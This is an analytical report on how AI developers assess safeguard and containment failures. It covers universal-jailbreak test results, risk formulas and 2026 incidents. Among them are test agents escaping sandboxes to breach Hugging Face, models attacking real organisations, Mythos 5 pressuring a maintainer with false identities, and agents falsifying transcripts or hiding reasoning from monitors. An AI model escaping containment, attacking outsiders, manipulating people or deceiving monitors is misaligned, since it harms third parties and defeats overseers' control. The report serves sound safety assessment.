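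Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. AISI has found that models can do more when testers allow them more computing power, so a low score may reflect a limit on computing power. But every model that AISI has checked for cheating attempted it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test, which can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on capability, which is therefore safe only if someone has checked that the model didn't succeed by cheating.

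### Attacks on deployed models

The best public comparison of deployed safeguards comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked models from four companies in June and July 2026, using the companies' ordinary paid interfaces. They used 1,500 attacks built mostly from publicly known methods. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. An attack qualified if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

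| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so the cost of finding the first matters more for risk than the total number. The costs here cover model usage fees and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the attacker's time and the effort of replacing closed accounts. But someone who copies a published jailbreak might pay almost nothing.

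The $14,200 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to break either of the two stronger models, given that the search broke neither. Because the figure is the same for both, it can't be used to tell which is better protected.

The totals would also mislead an assessor who cared only about biology, because the search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. It had found ten for Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) claims that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested", which seems inconsistent with the biology result.

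That result may be less reassuring than it looks. Timm and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and it missed a third of the harmful biology answers in a sample that people also checked. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would have scored only about 67%, too low to qualify as a universal jailbreak. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did qualify, so the misses can't have been that even, but the AI judge could have overlooked some universal jailbreaks. The clean results for Claude and GPT have better support, because people read 200 answers from earlier models in those two families and, after a second review of disputed cases, found no successful attack.

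Other testers have found that even strong safeguards can be bypassed with enough skilled effort. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI, in its first trends report from December 2025, had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. However, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. This is a large improvement, but several hours is still a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend months on an attack.

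Developers' own tests are less informative than they could be. FAR.AI notes that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, as OpenAI did with Astra, but calculating risk requires the share of attacks that succeed. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results in their comparison to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed that July. Results from before 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how well these two companies' current safeguards work.

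### What no successes in 1,500 attacks means

If each attack has a probability *p* of working, the probability that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,500 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.2%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of 1,500 failures in a row would be less than 5%. By the same reasoning, the 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

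Even at a 0.2% success rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one attack that works.

The bound also covers only attacks of the same kind as those in the test. It applies best to FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, for which it is 0.3%, because a program drew them randomly from a defined set of possible combinations. That set contains more than 100 million combinations, so even if none of the 1,000 worked, the set could still contain as many as 300,000 working attacks. The 500 expert attacks weren't a random sample, and they were much more effective. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. A bound based on random attacks could therefore greatly understate how often an expert would succeed.

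The evidence about new methods is even weaker. FAR.AI built its attacks around 23 core methods, none of which produced a universal jailbreak against the two stronger models. If the next method invented were like a random draw from the same source, the 95% upper bound on its chance of working would be about 12%. But people often design new methods to defeat a particular safeguard, and in that case the test provides no bound.

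Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt to the target's earlier responses. Such attacks cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So a model could withstand all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks and still be vulnerable to an attacker with more money or skill.

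Even expert testers can wrongly judge a flaw harmless if they stop their analysis too early. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After further analysis, they got past those protections about half the time.

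OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own alignment tests in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Tests with one layer switched off

FAR.AI attacked complete systems, so nobody can tell from a failed attack which safeguard stopped it. Refusal training alone might have been able to stop all 1,500 attacks, or most might have succeeded without the classifier. There would be zero successful attacks in either case, but a classifier outage would be far more dangerous in the second.

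Some tests isolate a single mitigation, as Anthropic's cyber comparison of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 nearly did. In October 2026, AISI tested the filtering of training data in open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that the filtering was effective but might not withstand further training. FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page describes a toolkit for measuring the gap between a safety-trained model and a "helpful-only" one, which shows how much protection a developer would lose if refusal training failed.

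None of these tests removes a single deployed system's safeguard layers in turn under the same attacks. Outsiders can't do this for a model they reach over the internet, because only the developer can switch its safeguards off. The developer could run such a test or let a trusted tester do so. AISI already runs tests with developers' classifiers disabled, under conditions meant to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Repeating some of those runs with the classifiers on would allow a comparison of results with and without them.

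The basic experiment on a system with refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring needs five versions: one with every layer on, three with a single layer off and one with every layer off. These show which single failure raises attackers' success rate most, but not what happens when two layers fail together. Testing every combination would take eight versions. A developer whose classifier and monitoring depend on the same settings file would also need to test the version with both of those off.

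Testers should also let attackers develop new attacks for each version of the system. Attacks designed for the full system may disguise a request to get past a classifier that is no longer running, and the disguise can make the answer less useful. Reusing these attacks would then understate how much easier misuse becomes during an outage.

### From attack results to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use safeguard tests to estimate yearly harm. The estimate covers "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks trying to cause a large-scale disaster. The central idea is that safeguards slow novices down, and that many will give up if the attack takes too long.

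The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Paid attackers then try to get answers to these requests from the protected model, and the developer records how long each additional answer takes them. An answer counts in full only if it is as helpful as one from the unprotected model. Closing the attackers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves them open and adds a time penalty each time an account would have been banned. A separate group of testers determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts.

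These times go into a model with several other inputs. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long people are willing to keep trying, and the probability of success after a given time without any AI. Capability tests help them estimate the same probability with an unprotected model, and how many requests a novice would make per day. The expected yearly harm is then

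*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many people would spend that long. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk that the protected model adds.

In the formula, safeguards move *p*(*t*) to later times. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model would reach a 10% chance of success after 20 days, and that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 30 days. With the protected model, the novice reaches that chance only after 50 days. If 40% of novices would keep going for 20 days but only 10% for 50, the safeguards cut the number who reach a 10% chance of success by three-quarters.

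If a novice could find a universal jailbreak in several hours, as AISI's experts did, the 20 days would become perhaps 21, and the safeguards would hardly lower the risk. They would help only to the extent that novices are slower than experts, lose time to bans or find that the developer has fixed the vulnerability. FAR.AI's $14,200 is less than a novice's maximum budget, so the clean result for Claude Fable 5 doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford to find a jailbreak.

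Clymer and colleagues also use the model to simulate a failure in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and a deployed AI system's safeguards suddenly stop working. They assume that the system then behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, because attempts at misuse take time. They conclude that a developer who corrects the problem within a month of noticing it can keep the risk below the limit. But this leaves the developer only two months to notice it, and Anthropic took about eleven months to discover that its biological classifiers weren't running on some platforms.

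The weakest assumption is that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues use the same value of *a* with and without the model, and their simulation assumes that a released jailbreak attracts no new attackers. But AI can increase the number of attackers, as it does in some of Murray and colleagues' cyberattack scenarios.

This matters most when the safeguards seem to work well. In the previous section's example, 20 attempts a year with a 0.2% chance of success give 0.04 disasters a year without AI. If a well-protected model raises that chance only to 0.21%, it adds 0.002 disasters a year with the same 20 attempts. If the model's reputation also leads ten more people to try each year, it adds 0.023, more than ten times as much, although the safeguards are just as strong. The developer therefore needs a separate, higher value of *a* for the world with the model.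 Using one cautiously high value for both worlds would also raise the baseline that the developer subtracts.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is less suited to cases where a person could cause great damage with a handful of answers or within a few days, because a safeguard that only slows people down offers little protection and the developer may have no chance to respond before the harm is done.

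## Mitigation failures in internal testing and real use

In 2026, several mitigations failed that nobody had planned to test, mostly while developers or their partners were measuring how well models could hack. These failures provide information, such as how long a fault lasts before anyone notices it, that developers can't get from staged tests, where they switch off one chosen safeguard at a time.

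### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests, so it relied mainly on containment. The models worked with software tools in sandboxes that had no direct internet access, and they fetched software packages through a shared internal service.

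According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through that service on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to pass the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This was a deliberate bypass by the models under test rather than by an outside attacker.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the attack for METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The same service therefore let agents past both the barrier to the internet and the barriers between sandboxes.

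OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, agents had reached the internet through the same service, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

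The alert that led to a full response came on 19 July, 11 days after the July escape and nearly eight weeks after the first successful escape in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these earlier signs. In June, the monitoring detected the problem but people misjudged it, so a test that measured only how often monitoring raises an alert would have overstated the monitoring's value. To estimate risk, an assessor also needs the share of alerts that lead someone to stop the model in time.

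OpenAI's mitigations did little to limit the harm. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day, according to the commentator Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI identified its models as the source. The agents' narrow aim probably also limited the harm, but developers can't count on that in future incidents.

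Earlier assessments had identified the general danger, but not the specific way it would arise at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* considered a model that could bypass both its sandbox and the monitoring of internal use. Trajectory Labs' *Could Frontier Labs’ Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?* recounts how METR examined, in February and March 2026, whether AI companies' internal agents could create a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In early July, OpenAI's incident response leaders still didn't know that the agents had a message board or understand why their communication mattered.

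OpenAI later tested how much its missing safeguards would have helped. When the models had the instructions and tools OpenAI uses in its products, their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of the original level. An automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These preliminary results come from OpenAI itself, but they are close to the comparison an assessor needs, which adds one layer of safeguards and keeps the task the same. They give little reason to expect the next capability test to be safer, because the developer will again want to measure the model without some of its safeguards.

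### Anthropic's models find an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing partner. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Containment failed because of this misconfiguration, and the models had no barrier to bypass.

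Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Luck and other people's defences limited the damage. The public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package removed it automatically after about an hour. The research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of that run. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

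The earliest of the three cases dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed and which went unnoticed for about seven months. In a letter from the US Congress to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the three-month delay partly reflects when another company had a breach. Without that breach, the failures might have lasted much longer. Anthropic describes the review as proactive, which is true in that no victim had complained.

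In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since checked which other layers would have worked. Its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents, and a set of classifiers for autonomous coding would have blocked two.

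Another monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had written that its environment was simulated and the monitor did not flag this claim as false. The same false claim would have caused both the model's own restraint and the monitor to fail, so adding the monitor would have protected Anthropic less than its results on the other incidents suggest.

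Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had favoured evidence that let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that a sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. An assessor relying on the July account would have listed the misconfiguration but missed the weakness in the models, which could matter anywhere a model has real access.

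Anthropic's system cards had already reported milder forms of both behaviours. But before these incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Readers of its published assessments therefore had some warning of these behaviours, but not of how severe they could become.

The four incidents each involved a different model, but all happened in misconfigured environments from the same partner. This is strong evidence of a shared cause, so the four cases are a poor guide to how often independent test environments fail. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari includes Meta's Muse Spark among similar incidents that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. An assessor would need to know who built and configured Meta's environment before counting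 that case as a separate failure.

### A test with safeguards off by design

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI began a cyber test of Mythos 5 in which the model attacked outsiders. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, so no barrier broke in this case. That left the model's training as an important protection for people outside the test.

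In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). In the case described in most detail, it tried to add malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. When the project's maintainer refused, the model used false identities to pressure them. The maintainer refused again, and the run reached its time limit. The attack failed because of the judgement of someone who had not agreed to take part in the test. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, so it went unnoticed for at most ten days.

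Anthropic later replayed the incident with changes. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% if researchers first edited its notes to warn that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. A clear warning might therefore be a useful mitigation before an attack begins, but would do almost nothing midway. To stop an attack in progress, testers would need a monitor that could end the run.

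These rates depend on the model as well as the test. Kumari reports that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of comparable replays.

### Failures that caused less visible harm

Some failures of control became public only because outsiders looked for them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website* (2026) relays a Reuters report that agents linked to OpenAI used a German website to exchange information in the spring. Researchers outside the company noticed this in August. The blogger Willison quotes Reuters as reporting that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI said it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it hadn't had a chance to review. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

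In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had breached an Australian government website and, separately, had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The Free Press Journal reports that the company was pausing training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards. The leak shows that even a small failure can harm a developer's own customers, since the much larger Hugging Face breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

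Other reviewers found gaps before anyone was known to have exploited them. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the repairs. Measuring how often monitors flag bad actions would miss the first kind of gap, because the monitors would never receive the actions.

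Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the model's chain of thought. It tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its reasoning, gradually making the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about an environment as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had underestimated the June alert.

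Ordinary security failures continue alongside these newer ones. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that in March, a misconfigured system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public, and a routine update released the source code of one of its products. The same month, attackers stole METR's key for running public models and spent its credits, and in May they tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). Neither organisation lost a model's weights, but an estimate of weight theft that considers only skilled attackers would leave out accidental publication by an employee.

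The table compares the better-documented failures, including two from Anthropic's August Risk Report.

| Failure | Kind | Time unnoticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents escape and attack Hugging Face | Deliberate bypass, by the models | 11 days from the July escape; OpenAI saw early signs in May | An alert at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |
| Anthropic's models attack real organisations from a partner's test environments | Misconfiguration | Up to about seven months | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
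| Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in AISI's test | Safeguards off by design; the model's training did not hold | At most ten days | AISI identified it |
| Agents could have hidden actions from OpenAI's monitoring | Gap open to deliberate bypass | Unknown | Review by METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its feedback platforms | Misconfiguration | About 11 months | Anthropic discovered it |
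| Contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview | Unauthorised access | Several weeks | An outside report |

The two longest failures were misconfigurations. The Hugging Face breach produced more signs because the agents overloaded a shared service and set off security tools. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an assessor has good reason to assume that a misconfiguration will take longer to detect than an outage.

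### How far incidents give a failure rate

Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. The incidents took place in six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them, so the rate per run is about 4.3 per 100,000. Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs.

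The September update added one incident, bringing the total to four. Anthropic also widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case of similar severity. The resulting rate is about one incident in 120 million transcripts, some 2,500 times lower than in July. Most of the added transcripts presumably came from settings in which a model had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone, so the lower rate does not mean the models became that much safer in six weeks.

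If incidents happen only in faulty environments, the average rate is the product of two quantities:

P(incident) = P(fault) × P(incident | fault)

Suppose 300 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection that nobody knew about, and all six bad runs were among them. The rate would be 2% in the faulty environments and zero in the others, so the average of 4.3 per 100,000 would describe neither group. If a developer planned 1,000 runs in a new partner's environment, the average would predict 0.04 bad runs, but the developer should expect 20 if that environment had the same fault. Another 141,000 runs in sealed environments would halve the average without reducing the risk to people exposed to the faulty ones.

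AISI's test gives some idea of how high the second quantity can be. It found harmful actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, about 5,000 times Anthropic's average rate per run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and counted a wider range of harmful actions. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) gives AISI's result as 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, perhaps because that total includes other models. Including models that take harmful actions less often would lower the overall rate, just as pooling sealed environments with faulty ones would.

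Impossible tasks also make failures cluster. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and at least some of those have no valid solution. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A developer could therefore lower the risk by removing impossible tasks, and an assessor should estimate the failure rate separately for tests that still contain them.

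Runs can also influence one another. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared tools, stolen credentials and instructions through the message board, so their failures were not independent. Counting them as 700 separate failures would make the evidence look far more precise than it is. It is safer to count the breach as one event when estimating frequency, although the number of agents still matters for estimating harm.

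Incidents are therefore more useful for estimating what happens after a fault than how common faults are. To estimate how common they are, a developer could inspect a random sample of its own and its partners' test environments and count how many have an open connection or an impossible task. This would work even if no model had yet exploited any of these faults.

### What the record leaves out

Companies disclosed most of these cases voluntarily. The Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. That figure includes any action that independent evaluators would consider problematic, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real harm, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's three or four break-ins. But it suggests that the published cases are a small and probably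 unrepresentative selection, weighted towards those that affected another organisation.

Public databases don't necessarily correct this. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of an article about Anthropic's disclosure. Counting the entry and the disclosure separately would count the same evidence twice.

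Detection times are also biased. A failure can enter the table only after someone has found it, so the failures that last longest are the most likely to be missing. Models may also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to make it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the such attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but an investigator would want to know which records are safe from tampering before estimating how many incidents the monitoring missed. Business Standard relays an Axios report that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving monitors misleading explanations.

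Outside investigators have seen only part of the evidence. OpenAI chose the scope of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. Fortune (2026) notes that it covered only a few days in July. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They stand by their conclusions but admit they were aware of not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. In the separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

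Most of the best-documented cases also come from tests without the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. The rates in these tests would probably overstate how often a deployed model attacks someone, since a customer's model normally has classifiers and no instruction to hack. Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use. It also argues that the deployed safeguards would have blocked them, but this is true only if those safeguards are running, and the gap in its biological classifiers shows that they may not be.

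According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller investigation would need independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. With that access, they could replay an incident with each missing safeguard restored and check the developer's estimate of its effect.

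## How to choose which mitigation failures to assess

A model with five mitigations that each either work or fail can be in 2⁵, or 32, states. All five mitigations work in one state, one fails in five states, two fail in ten, and three or more fail in the other sixteen. If each mitigation can fail in five ways (bypass, outage, misconfiguration, removal or gradual loss of effectiveness), there are 25 single failures, 250 pairs of failures and 7,776 states in total, which would take one assessor about 30 years at one working day per state.

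Some of these states are impossible. Refusal training, for example, can't have an outage. The count also leaves out causes. Staff could misconfigure a classifier in dozens of ways, and each might need a different fix. An assessor therefore has to find the failures that could matter and then decide which deserve a separate risk estimate.

### Methods for listing failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team writes down how each part of a system could fail, what might cause the failure, what would happen next and which controls already exist. In an extended version, the team ranks the failures by scoring each one for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplying the scores. For example, a classifier not running on one route to the model might score 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives 243.

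These products are only a rough guide. A rare, undetectable catastrophe (10 × 1 × 10) scores 100, the same as a moderate problem that is fairly likely and fairly hard to detect (5 × 4 × 5). Anyone assessing severe harm should therefore look at every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* illustrates the method with a model's alignment training. The failure is a model that learns to deceive, and the cause is training that rewarded answers that tricked human reviewers. Deception is hard to detect by definition, so this failure ranks very high even if it is unlikely. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method beyond technical parts to people, adversaries and governance. Its list of causes includes unclear escalation paths and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.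 An FMEA of OpenAI's test environment that covered only software would have missed the on-call staff who advised in June that a run didn't have to stop.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how a process should work. The team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step to find ways it could deviate. For the step "the classifier screens requests", "no" could mean that the classifier is down or that some requests bypass it. "Less" could mean that it checks questions but not answers. "More" could mean that it blocks so many honest biologists that the developer moves them to a less protected version. Someone who asked only how the classifier could break might miss this last problem.

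*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes both methods among non-probabilistic strategies for systems built on language models. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers developed such methods for bounded, predictable systems. A HAZOP team needs to know what each step is supposed to do, which is hard to specify for a model that can attempt almost any task.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can also find harm that occurs when no part has failed. It has four stages:

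1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what feedback they get.
3. Ask how each command could become unsafe. Someone might not give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.

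For the command "close this account", a reviewer might never close a dangerous user's account, close a harmless user's account by mistake, close the right one too late or reopen it too soon. If the monitoring system flags dangerous users within a day and reviewers always close their accounts within the two days their rules allow, a user who needs only three hours can still get the answers before the account is closed. An FMEA could easily miss this, because the monitoring and the review both worked as designed.

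### What STPA found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for internal research. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the threat is that it sends the company's confidential code to outsiders. Mylius followed one of 18 listed hazards in detail.

Several of the causes were human or organisational. Staff might detect an attempt but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. The agent might influence the person who reviews its work. Another cause was technical: a reset might fail without anyone noticing, because nothing checks that it worked. An earlier outline of a safety case for the same system had not made these causes explicit, although it wasn't meant to be exhaustive.

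Mylius explored only four unsafe commands, chosen for variety, and no second team analysed the system by another method. We therefore can't tell from the exercise how much more STPA finds than a good workshop would, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. There is some evidence from Google that STPA is useful in practice. Two engineers there spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

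*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method to AI and finds possible sources of harm in development as well as operation, so an assessor who considers only what happens after release would miss some of them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the method to identify hazards in how agents and tools interact, then proposes rules on where data may flow that are meant to make unsafe transfers impossible.

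*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers analyse hazards. These tools' own hazards include unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the whole analysis. Assessors who use an AI model to list failures should therefore also list the ways that model could fail, especially if it is the model under assessment.

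The methods also differ in how much effort they take. In its 2014 safety standard for nuclear facilities other than reactors, the US Department of Energy recommends simple "what if" questions for simple operations, HAZOP or FMEA for complex ones, and fault or event trees for specific hazards that need detailed study. A developer could similarly run an FMEA on all its mitigations and use STPA only where people and automated systems depend on each other, such as in handling alerts.

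### Analysing hazards without controls first

Under the same standard, contractors must first evaluate each accident as if there were no controls to prevent it or limit the damage. They estimate how likely it is and how much it would harm workers and the public, then examine the controls. They must also give a reason for excluding any hazard they have identified.

This rule transfers well to AI. It stops an assessor from dropping a scenario just because a mitigation is supposed to prevent it, and it gives the unmitigated risk, which is normally an upper bound on the risk from any failure. The bound is weaker for AI, though. Nuclear contractors can calculate it from the largest quantity of material that a facility stores or uses, but an AI developer has to rely on tests that might miss some of a model's capabilities, so it has to add an allowance for those.

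An assessor can also borrow the department's way of grouping accidents. Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) allows a detailed calculation for the worst cases, followed by an argument that these cover the milder ones. The guidance also lets a contractor assume that a filter that removes 99.9% of particles cuts the consequences by a factor of 1,000. This assumption doesn't carry over to AI classifiers, because the share of dangerous requests a classifier blocks can fall sharply once attackers have studied it.

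People may not adopt a rule even if it is good. Existing facilities are allowed to keep using the 1994 version, and DNFSB's *Implementation of Department of Energy Standard 3009-2014*, from the board that oversees safety at US defence nuclear sites, finds that the 2014 version is not widely used. A similar exemption for existing AI models would matter less for those that developers replace within months, but open models can stay in use indefinitely.

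### One failure at a time

Nuclear regulators also limit the list by applying the single-failure criterion, which requires safety systems to work despite any one failure. The US Code of Federal Regulations, for example, requires a reactor's onsite electrical supplies to perform their safety functions "assuming a single failure".

Applied to AI, the criterion would require the risk to stay acceptable when any one mitigation fails. A developer with five mitigations would have only five cases to check. The classifier and monitoring in the earlier hypothetical calculation would not meet this criterion, because losing either one pushes the risk above the limit of 0.002 events a year. The developer would have to add another mitigation or make the model stop answering whenever either one failed.

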